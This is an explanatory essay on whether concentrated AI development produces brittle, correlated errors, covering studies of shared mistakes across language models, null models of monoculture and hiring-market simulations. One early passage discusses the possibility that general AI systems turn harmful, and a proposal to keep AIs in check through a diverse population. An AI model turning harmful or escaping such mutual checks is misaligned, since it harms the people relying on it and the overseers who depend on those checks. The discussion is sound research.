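# Does centralized AI produce brittle, overfitted and uncorrectable results? The evidence on monoculture, homogenisation and model collapse

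## The claim and the terms it uses

Centralisation in AI is the concentration of training data, models, deployment or control in few hands. Many people object to it because it makes a few companies powerful. Some critics add that it makes the AI itself worse. They say that when a few companies train similar models on similar data and everyone uses them, the results are brittle, overfitted and unable to correct themselves. Brittle systems work well in usual conditions but fail badly or widely when conditions change. Overfitted systems match the training data or the target measure so closely that they do worse on new cases or on the real goal. These critics draw on two older arguments, that a single crop is vulnerable to a single blight and that central planners know too little to plan well.

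### Who makes the claim

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), written by economists, political theorists and computer scientists, is the fullest political statement of the claim. It criticises the research programme of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory, which it describes as committed to competing with humans, making machines autonomous, and putting capital and decisions under a small group of engineers. Its argument against concentrating control in this way draws on Soviet planning, in which planners could not see the local details they needed to carry out their plans. The paper argues that a central system without such information over-optimises the narrow criteria it does have. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people wanted from it once it becomes a target. Social media platforms, for example, maximised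 clicks and engagement, which are easy to count but correlate poorly with customer satisfaction.

The essayist Venkatesh Rao makes a more technical version of the claim in *What if bigger models, like bigger stars, fail faster?*, which he wrote with AI assistance. He argues that the supply of good training data grows slowly while model sizes have grown by orders of magnitude, so the largest models learn the stable structure of a culture and then fit its accidents and passing fashions too. As culture, software and facts change after training, he thinks a small model degrades slowly, while a large one degrades quickly and fails sharply. Rao offers no measurements. His argument is about the size of models, not the number of companies, and it bears on centralisation mainly because few organisations can afford the largest models.

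In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue from the theory of computation that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently general AI system will act as people intend. As a safety measure, they propose a diverse population of AIs that keep one another in check. Their preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), argues that if the agents' objectives are independent, the chance that all of them turn harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. For example, three independent agents that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in a thousand, while three copies of one such agent will fail together one time in ten. The safety benefit therefore depends largely on whether AI systems from different makers are independent.

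Mateos-Garcia and Klinger argue in an essay for the OECD that if everyone adopts one design and it turns out to have a defect, there may be no alternative ready to replace it, as happened with the combustion engine once the harm from its emissions became clear. They had reason to think AI research was narrowing, because in a set of about 100,000 AI papers, the variety of topics stopped growing in the mid-2010s, and companies worked on a narrower range than universities did.

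None of these authors makes the whole claim. Siddarth and colleagues apply the word "brittle" to technology built to match and replace human abilities, which a hundred small firms could build just as well as one large one. But the arguments fit together and are stronger combined than any is alone. In the combined argument, a few developers who don't know most local circumstances optimize hard for the same measurable targets, using much the same data, so their models share the resulting mistakes. Those mistakes reach everyone because everyone uses the models, and because the alternatives have declined, nobody still works differently enough to notice them.

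### The case for concentration

A developer pays for a training run once and can then serve any number of users, so a developer with more users can afford a better model. Most organisations cannot spend on the scale required. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks the industry, put the projected capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $770 billion for 2026. The best models are closed, meaning that users can reach them only through services the developer controls or licenses. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that closed models held the top four places on one widely used index of capability on 1 September 2026. The next four were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight models were only about four months behind, so on this evidence, choosing one means giving up a modest amount of capability.

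The argument about brittleness also depends on how good the models are. Suppose one excellent model errs in 2% of cases and five mediocre models err in 6% each. If people divide themselves among the five, they will encounter three times as many errors. But if the five err independently, all of them will fail in fewer than one case in a million, whereas people in the 2% of cases that the single model gets wrong have no other model to consult. Which arrangement is better depends on whether a second opinion would help the person concerned and whether the five models' errors are in fact independent.

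Safety work is also expensive, and much of the cost is fixed. A developer has to test a model for dangerous abilities, pay people to attack it and watch for misuse whether it has a thousand users or a billion. There is some sign that this work helps. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), a summary of the experiments by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, notes that commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, though the same rigidity made them harder to correct once off course. More AI developers also means more chances for one to be careless or malicious. When the writer Ramez Naam argued that history favours a world of many AIs over one supremely trusted system, a reader objected that nobody would welcome a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

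Then there is repair. A company that runs its model on its own servers can correct a fault once, and every user has the correction. Nobody can do that for a model that thousands of organisations have downloaded, since each of them has to hear of the fault and replace its own copy. (A bad update travels by the same route, so the advantage depends on the company noticing its mistakes quickly.)

Mateos-Garcia and Klinger concede that the narrowing they found might make research more efficient by sparing people dead ends. They measured the loss of variety but not its effect on resilience.

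### Data, models, deployment and control

People who call AI centralised may have any of four things in mind, and the figures for them differ a good deal.

*Data* is the hardest to count, because developers seldom disclose what they train on. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Much valuable data never reaches the large developers. *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, by Singh, Lu and colleagues, gives the example of records that hospitals, laboratories and individuals keep in separate stores. Ownership is also a poor guide to how varied the data is, because ten developers may each hold their own copy of much the same public web pages.

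*Models* are concentrated when a few of them account for most of the use. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. The pattern is different on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from dozens of laboratories. It measures usage in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reported that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% at the start of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, although closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reported that open-weight models reached 56% of tokens in August on a similar service run by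 the company Vercel. Neither service covers the much larger group of people who use chatbots directly.

For that public, the relevant measure is *deployment*, meaning whose products bring AI to people. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, cited estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market for AI assistants in May 2026, Google's Gemini 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3%. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) puts ChatGPT far ahead of five rivals in September. The two estimates need not conflict, because Graphite's counts sessions, while Sensor Tower's shares match its totals of monthly users, which Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives as 1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day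 and Gemini once a month adds one user to each, but hundreds of sessions to ChatGPT.

*Control* is the power to decide what developers build and on what terms. Computing power is a rough proxy for it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the companies that own chips are not always the ones that use them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. It also ranks OpenAI first among developers in computing power used, though its lead over Google DeepMind is narrow and uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the leading laboratories do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, but they may take a much larger share within a few years.

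### Training, perplexity and overfitting

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training begins with a huge body of text, cut into tokens. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. In the next stage, preference tuning, human raters compare the model's answers. Developers then adjust the model towards highly rated answers, often using scores from a second model trained to imitate the raters' judgements.

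Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave each of those tokens a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20: it was as unsure as someone choosing among twenty equally likely options. Lower is better.

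A model is overfitting when its perplexity keeps falling on the training text but starts to rise on unseen text of the same kind. A model can also overfit a target, so that its answers score higher and higher with the imitation rater while real people like them less. Siddarth and colleagues worry about this sort of failure. Part of Rao's complaint is that models go out of date, which is strictly neither kind of overfitting. A model that learned the world of 2025 perfectly, and predicts unseen text from that year as well as its training text, will still be wrong about whatever changed in 2026, as would a smaller model.

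Brittleness is about how a system fails, so average accuracy is a poor measure of it. A brittle system can outperform a sturdier one for years, until conditions change. Overfitting is one of several causes. If a thousand hospitals depend on one data centre, the arrangement is brittle however well the model has learned, because a single power cut can affect them all. A system is self-correcting when people or other systems notice its errors, someone who can act on them finds out, and the resulting change makes those errors rarer.

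Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of outputs, decisions or ideas across a population. Either can occur without the other. Outcome homogenisation is the special case in which the same individuals or groups get the same result, typically rejection, from many decision-makers.

### Centralisation without sameness, and sameness without centralisation

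Models have correlated errors when they go wrong on the same items more often than independent models would. For example, ten banks could each buy a model from a different developer, but if all ten developers trained on the same old lending records, all ten models could wrongly turn down the same borderline applicant. The applicant would then get no loan, even though the market for models is not concentrated.

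If all ten banks instead use one company's model, the company could settle borderline cases with a separate random draw at each bank that rejects half the time. The chance that all ten banks reject a borderline applicant is then $(1/2)^{10}$, or one in 1,024, so decisions vary between banks even though one company controls them all.

Actual markets mix the two. OpenRouter counted 131 companies running models for its customers in 2026, up from 78, and several of them often compete to serve the same model. Deployment of that model is then spread across companies that all use the same weights. A customer who switches companies avoids the first one's outages but still gets the model's flaws.

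The claim that centralised AI gives brittle, overfitted and uncorrectable results thus breaks up into questions that may have different answers:

- Do models from different developers make the same mistakes more often than chance and their general accuracy would explain?
- When many employers use the same algorithm, does it shut the same people out everywhere?
- How far does a single fault, attack or bad update travel when many products depend on one model or one provider?
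- Are large, centrally trained models in fact overfitted?
- How similar are the outputs of different models, and do people who use them come to write, judge and research more alike?
- Does training on synthetic data, which models produce instead of people or measurement, cause model collapse? That is a loss of quality or variety over successive generations of models, beginning in the tails, the rare cases of a distribution.
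- Is model collapse happening outside the laboratory, and would a larger number of separate models prevent it?
- Can concentrated AI notice and correct its own errors, or does that take a more varied population of systems?

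## Why separately built models make the same mistakes

Several arguments for having many AI systems assume that the systems fail independently. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues rely on this assumption when they argue that a large population of AIs is unlikely to turn harmful all at once. Developers also rely on it when they avoid slow, expensive human grading by having several language models grade an answer and taking the majority view. If the models share their mistakes, adding more of them helps little, and a short formula can be used to calculate how much.

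### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose $k$ judges each estimate some quantity. Their errors all have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. The error of their average then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1+(k-1)r\bigr).$$

The average of $n$ independent judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

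$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

Ten judges count as ten independent judges if $r=0$, but as only $10/5.5$, or about 1.8, if $r=0.5$. Even a thousand judges with $r=0.5$ would count as slightly fewer than two, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted an error whenever a model disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8%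 of the time. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The best single model beat the panel on two other datasets.

Studies of other tasks report similar figures. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models correlated at 0.59, so thirty such estimates would provide only as much information as 1.65 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the fifteen models tested had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

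A panel's effective number depends on what the panel is used for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same kind of sentence task. When they counted only whether each model matched the accepted label, the panel was worth about two votes. When they compared the spread of the models' answers with that of human answers, it was worth between 2.3 and 3.75 randomly chosen people, depending on the dataset. The formula also leaves out any bias that is the same on every item. If ten judges all overrate every essay by one mark, their average is also one mark too high.

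### Shared errors across hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured shared errors on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on HuggingFace, a site that hosts open models. They also used the answers of 71 models, mostly from larger companies, to 14,042 questions from Helm, a set of evaluations run at Stanford University. Finally, they had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

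Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore measured how often both models in a pair gave the same wrong answer, counting only the questions that both got wrong. A Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the HuggingFace questions have nine wrong options, so chance agreement is much lower. For the résumés, the researchers instead correlated the models' errors, meaning the differences between each model's ratings and the human ratings.

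| | HuggingFace | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 0.127 | 0.333 | – |
| Average agreement when both models err | 0.423 | 0.60 | – |
| Typical correlation of rating errors | – | – | 0.65 |
| Increase if both come from one company | 0.066 | 0.022 | 0.021 (not significant) |
| Increase if both share an architecture | 0.076 | – | – |
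| Variation that the regression explains | 34% | 61% | 42% |

For every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm, when both models were wrong, they gave the same answer more often than if they had picked wrong answers at random. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

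The lower rows of the table come from a regression, which estimates how much each feature of a pair of models adds to their agreement when the other features stay the same. More accurate models also agreed more. On Helm, the regression predicts agreement of 0.60 for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 0.74 if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Kim and colleagues conclude that models' errors are converging as the models improve.

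The résumé figure needs more caution because each model's error is its rating minus a human's. Any quirk in the human rating therefore enters the errors of all 20 models and raises the correlation between them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the human ratings are subjective.

They then traced two consequences, one of which affects models that grade other models. A judge that uses its own answers as the key marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. On Helm, judges therefore inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Judges also marked down more accurate models, because they rejected right answers to questions they got wrong themselves.

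The other is a simulated labour market. Each employer uses a language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviews the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants randomly and independently, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. When each employer instead picked a language model at random, around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. (Some may have been poor candidates whom nobody should have interviewed.) If all the employers had used one model, 75% would have got none. Limiting employers to different models from a single company, or to each company's latest model, excluded only somewhat more people than letting them pick at random from all 20 models. In this simulation, whether employers shared one model mattered much more than whether one company owned all the models.

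Kim and colleagues also looked at outcomes other than exclusion, in a second simulation where 30 employers with one vacancy each compete for 60 applicants. Among the arrangements that used language models, a single shared model was worst at getting the best applicants hired, in line with Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory of monoculture. The latest models did best, because their accuracy outweighed their similarity. But applicants who found jobs under a single model got employers they liked better, because employers wanted the same applicants, who could then choose between them. Sending out many applications also helped less under a single model. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with about seven times as likely when employers' preferences were random.

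### Where shared mistakes could come from

The most obvious cause is shared training data. Developers train on much of the same public text, so their models can all pick up its common false beliefs and miss whatever it leaves out. Developers also use similar preference tuning, and if their human raters reward the same confident but mistaken answer, their models will learn the same mistake. Developers may also train models on the outputs of other developers' models, which would pass on errors directly.

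Nobody can easily separate these causes in the leading models, because their developers disclose so little about how they train them. Kim and colleagues estimated by regression that two otherwise average HuggingFace models with neither a company nor an architecture in common still gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions they both got wrong, against 13% expected by chance. Sharing a company and sharing an architecture each added seven or eight percentage points. Many of the HuggingFace models are adaptations of a few base models, so pairs with the same architecture often have the same starting weights too. Most of the agreement above chance must come from something that models have in common across companies and architectures, or from the questions themselves.

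Studies disagree about how much a model's family, the set of related models released by one developer, affects which errors it makes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges checked product labels for online shops. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so adding another family to the panel helped more than adding another prompt. But in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than models from different families. Errors can also correlate strongly across companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77.

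Kim and colleagues suggest that models may err alike because they come to represent information internally in similar ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) shows why this is hard to establish. On a common measure of similarity between two models' internal states, which runs from 0 to 1, trained models scored 0.61 on average, while untrained models with random weights scored 0.86. Much of the similarity found with this measure must therefore come from the design of the networks.

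Learning from a common teacher could also make models alike, and one study has tested this directly. Meta and Google trained some of their small models to imitate larger ones, a technique called distillation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes an arrangement of categories inside fourteen small models and tests a preregistered prediction that models trained without a teacher would fit the shared arrangement less well. The prediction failed, as the two models without a teacher ranked fifth and seventh of the fourteen, ahead of both of Meta's distilled models. This result is about internal structure, so distillation might still pass on particular wrong answers. The effect of preference tuning would be comparatively simple to test, because many open-weight developers publish a model both before and after tuning, and one could check whether errors are more correlated afterwards.

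### How much agreement to expect

Random guessing is a low baseline. Suppose that on a typical Helm question one tempting wrong option attracts 70% of wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each. Two unrelated models that both answer wrongly will then choose the same option with probability $0.7^2+0.15^2+0.15^2$, or about 0.54. That is much closer to the 0.60 that Kim and colleagues observed than to the one third expected from random guessing.

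Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) generalised this kind of doubt in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers.) They point out that anyone who says models agree too much must have a null model, an account of how much agreement to expect without monoculture. In the simplest null model, each AI model has an overall accuracy and errs independently of the others. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues used such a null model in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) and found that commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon all succeeded or all failed on the same cases more often than independent systems would.

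A null model based on accuracy alone doesn't account for some questions being harder than others. For example, two models might take a test in which half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each model gets 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, and their errors are independent within each half. Each is wrong on 40% of the whole test, so the null model predicts that both will be wrong on $0.4^2=16\%$ of it. In fact, both will be wrong on 1% of the easy questions and 49% of the hard ones, which is 25% of the test. Their errors have a correlation of 0.375, close to the figure Kohli measured, even though neither model influences the other.

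To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues borrowed item response theory from educational testing. Its basic equation gives the probability that model $j$ answers item $i$ correctly:

$$\Pr(Y_{ij}=1)=\sigma(a_i\theta_j+d_i).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Jo and colleagues fitted these values to the Helm and HuggingFace answers, subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result, and correlated what was left over for each pair of models. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the null model could also allow for tempting wrong options.

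When the difficulty term was fixed at zero, the models looked strongly correlated, as they do under Kim and colleagues' method and a related one used by Goel and colleagues. Most of the correlation disappeared once difficulty could vary, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues had no outside measure of difficulty, so they inferred it from which questions the models got wrong. If every model learned the same false claim from the same web pages, this method would count the affected questions as hard. The result therefore doesn't establish that there is little monoculture and that models fail together because some questions are hard.

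In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training. The correlation between them seemed to vanish, then reappeared as other companies' models were added. The same thing happened in a fully controlled task, predicting from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty models of one type, random forests, seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone. The correlation emerged as the researchers added models of two other types and then 25 artificial ones whose successes were independent by construction. In a uniform set of models, no model gets the "hard" questions right, so the analysis can't show that they are hard only for models of that kind. Jo and colleagues also prove that estimates of difficulty and ability become more stable as the models and questions become more varied, so monoculture is hardest to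 measure when the models are most alike.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a null model with enough freedom can account for any agreement between models. With $m$ models, there are $2^m$ possible patterns of right and wrong answers to a question. Suppose each pattern corresponds to a hidden type of question, and a question's type determines which models get it right. Once the type is known, each model's result is certain, so the results cannot be correlated. This null model fits any data perfectly and leaves no correlation to count as monoculture, but it explains nothing because it only lists what happened. Less extreme versions behave similarly. As they allowed each model more separate kinds of ability, up to 64, the remaining correlation on both leaderboards shrank towards zero.

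### What survives the challenge

Jo and colleagues still see evidence of some real monoculture among the HuggingFace models. When they allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models fell into two clusters. These corresponded more closely to who had made the models and which families they belonged to, and did not reflect strengths in different subjects, such as mathematics and reading. On Helm, the models differed along a single scale of overall ability. Jo and colleagues leave open whether this means the models err independently once difficulty is allowed for or are too alike for the method to tell.

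Kim and colleagues' claim that better models are converging is more open to doubt. A very accurate model gets only the hardest questions wrong, along with those whose official answer is mistaken, and two unrelated models might well choose the same option on such questions. Kim and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that better models may choose some wrong answers because those answers are closer to correct. Their finding about companies and architectures holds up better, because all pairs of models answered the same questions and the regression controls for accuracy.

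Kohli's study partly tests whether difficulty explains the shared mistakes, because it measures difficulty independently of the models, by how much the 100 human annotators disagreed about each item. Sorting the items into three levels of disagreement accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Ten levels accounted for 13.5%, and on every dataset at least 66% of the gap remained. So for the most part, the models were not failing together on items that people also found hard. In half of the mistakes that all nine models made together, they marked a contradiction where most people saw none. However, human disagreement would not reveal whether some questions are easy for people but hard for any language model, however its developers trained it.

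Other studies have used stricter null models. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. After Ali removed the effect of lucky guesses, only a marginal excess remained, which seemed to come from that model and two pairs of near-duplicates. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for such preferences by comparing actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance from each model's own mix of wrong answers. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 still chose the same wrong option as each of two Claude models in 67% and 71% of their joint errors, compared with 31% and 38% expected by chance. These figures rest on only 14 or 15 joint errors per pair,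 and flawed questions could account for some of those errors.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each question, it compares a pair's agreement with how often the other models' wrong answers coincide. This works well for finding two unusually similar models, but it cannot detect a misconception that every model shares, because that raises the baseline along with the pair's agreement.

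How much the choice of null model matters depends on what one wants to know. Someone who asks three chatbots about a drug interaction and gets the same wrong answer from each is no better off if the question was objectively hard. That person's risk depends on how often the models fail together, which is the same under any null model. Anyone deciding how to reduce these joint failures, however, needs to know their cause. Developers with different data could help if the models fail together because they learned from the same flawed text, but more developers would add little if the questions are hard for any system that could be built today.

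*Monoculture or Multiplicity*, by Gorecki and Hardt, tests the fear that all models will decide alike and shut the same people out everywhere, and the opposite fear that equally accurate models will disagree so much that a person's outcome depends on which one an institution happened to buy. Gorecki and Hardt ran 50 models, from small open ones to leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The results fell between the two extremes. The models were similar, but few people were rejected by all of them, and rewording the prompt was enough to produce some variety even from a single model. This is somewhat at odds with the simulation by Kim and colleagues, given the 20% who got no interviews there. The employers in that simulation could interview only a quarter of applicants however many were suitable, which makes it easier for someone to be rejected everywhere.

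### Training models to fail on different cases

If shared data causes shared errors, better training on the same data might still remove them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows when this is possible. It studies how $k$ institutions, such as banks, can each get an accurate model for a yes-or-no decision while keeping down the chance that all $k$ models are wrong about the same person.

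Their first result sets a minimum on the data needed to make joint failure unlikely. Suppose 1% of applicants belong to a group who are creditworthy for reasons that other applicants' records do not show. In a random sample of 100 past records, the chance that nobody from this group appears is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If that happens, nothing in the data distinguishes these applicants from people who should be refused, and all $k$ models may refuse them, whatever training method the banks use. Bringing the chance of a missing group below one in a thousand takes 688 records, nearly seven times as many. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, no learning method can bring the chance of joint failure down to $\gamma$ unless the amount of data grows in proportion to $\log(1/\gamma)$.

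Other errors come from chance in the training procedure, such as the random weights from which it starts, and these are easier to deal with. Suppose a single training run gets a particular person wrong with probability $q$, where $q$ is less than a half. Suppose also that the procedure is replicable, meaning that if it repeats the same random choices on a fresh sample of data, its decision about that person stays the same with probability at least $1-\rho$. Cohen and colleagues show that if the banks train $k$ models on one shared sample, each with its own random choices, the chance that all of them get the person wrong is at most

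$$(2q+\sqrt{\rho})^k,$$

and that this holds for all but a fraction $\sqrt{\rho}$ of the samples they might have drawn. With $q=0.1$, $\rho=0.01$ and five banks, the bound is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%, for at least 90% of samples.

A procedure that gives stable results can still produce models that differ. If new data hardly ever changes a decision, any remaining errors must depend mostly on the random choices. Since the procedure is usually right about this person, most random choices lead to the right decision, and each bank that makes its own random choices has a separate chance of being right.

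Replicable training needs a great deal of data, however. If replicability is not itself the goal, Cohen and colleagues recommend the simpler method of training each bank's model on a separate set of records. If every set is as large as the original sample, the chance that all five models are wrong about the person falls to $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. Splitting the original sample can help even when there is no extra data. In the setting they study, where some rule in the class being learned fits the truth exactly, the share of cases that two models trained on separate halves both get wrong shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of records $n$ grows. The error of one model trained on all the records can, in the worst case, shrink only in proportion to $(\log n)/n$.

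These theorems are about simple classifiers, and institutions that adapt the same pretrained language model have another source of shared error. But the theorems suggest that even a single company could bring its models' errors much closer to independent by training ten models on ten separate sets of records.

People who use models without training them can still choose which ones to combine. Li and colleagues started with panels of their five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members of each. This raised the diversity of the panel's errors by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The replacements ranked 15th or lower out of 32 for accuracy. The models they replaced were all in the top six, but made largely the same mistakes as the panel's other strong models.

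## What happens when many employers use the same algorithm

Someone who runs a panel of AI judges gets the whole benefit of replacing an accurate judge with a more unusual one. An employer has much less reason to choose an unusual hiring tool, because it alone would lose accuracy but it would share the gain from a more varied labour market with its competitors. Each employer will therefore probably buy the most accurate tool on offer, and all of them may end up with the same one.

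### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hires

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that employers who use the same algorithm can all end up worse off, even if the algorithm never breaks down. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own judgement or an algorithm available to both. The firms' own judgements err independently, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

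Suppose there are three candidates, one good and two of no use to either firm. The algorithm ranks the good candidate first with probability 0.7, and each firm using its own judgement does so with probability 0.6. Otherwise, the good candidate is equally likely to come second or last.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two candidates on the same list. They miss the good candidate only when the algorithm ranks that person last, which has probability 0.15, so one of them hires the good candidate with probability 0.85.

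If both firms use their own judgement, the first to hire picks the good candidate with probability 0.6. If it fails, it has hired one of the two poor candidates, so the second firm only has to rank the good candidate above the other poor one. It does so with probability 0.7, which is 0.6 for ranking the good candidate first plus 0.1 for ranking them second, behind the candidate already hired. The probability that one of the firms hires the good candidate is therefore $0.6+0.4\times0.7=0.88$, which is higher than with the algorithm.

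Yet each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses the algorithm | 0.425 | 0.505 |
| This firm uses its own judgement | 0.405 | 0.44 |

For example, if only one firm uses the algorithm, it has a 0.7 chance of getting the good candidate when it hires first. When it hires second, its chance is 0.31, because the other firm misses the good candidate 40% of the time and the algorithm then picks the right one of the remaining two with probability 0.775. Its average chance is 0.505, compared with 0.44 for each firm if neither uses the algorithm. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a chance of 0.425. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's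 journey slower.

The best arrangement in this example is for only one firm to use the algorithm, which gives the good candidate a 0.91 probability of being hired. The algorithm helps when one firm uses it, but a second firm using it adds no new information. Both firms choose the algorithm, even though they would do better if both used their own judgement, only when its chance of ranking the good candidate first is between about 0.67 and 0.76. Below that range, a firm whose competitor used the algorithm would prefer its own judgement. Above it, two firms sharing the algorithm would do better than two firms judging for themselves.

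Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists, however accurate the firms' own judgement is, if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when the earlier firm's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In Plackett–Luce, another standard model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. With a third kind of error and fifteen candidates, a firm can be better off sharing its competitor's ranking than using an equally accurate one of its own.

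The losses they calculate are small. In one case with three candidates, the firms' combined hires are worth about 4% less than if both firms had used their own judgement. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. The losses could be larger where firms also waste effort pursuing the same people. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) find that firms on a common platform concentrate on the same applicants unless they can see how many competitors are interviewing each one. The platform could supply that information because all the firms are its customers.

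### Who gains and loses when jobs are fixed

Candidates in this model take whatever offer they get, but in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) they accept the offer they like best. Many firms estimate the true value of many applicants, with some random error. Under monoculture all firms make the same error about a given applicant, while under polyculture each firm makes its own. Every firm makes offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, which settles at the level that just fills the jobs.

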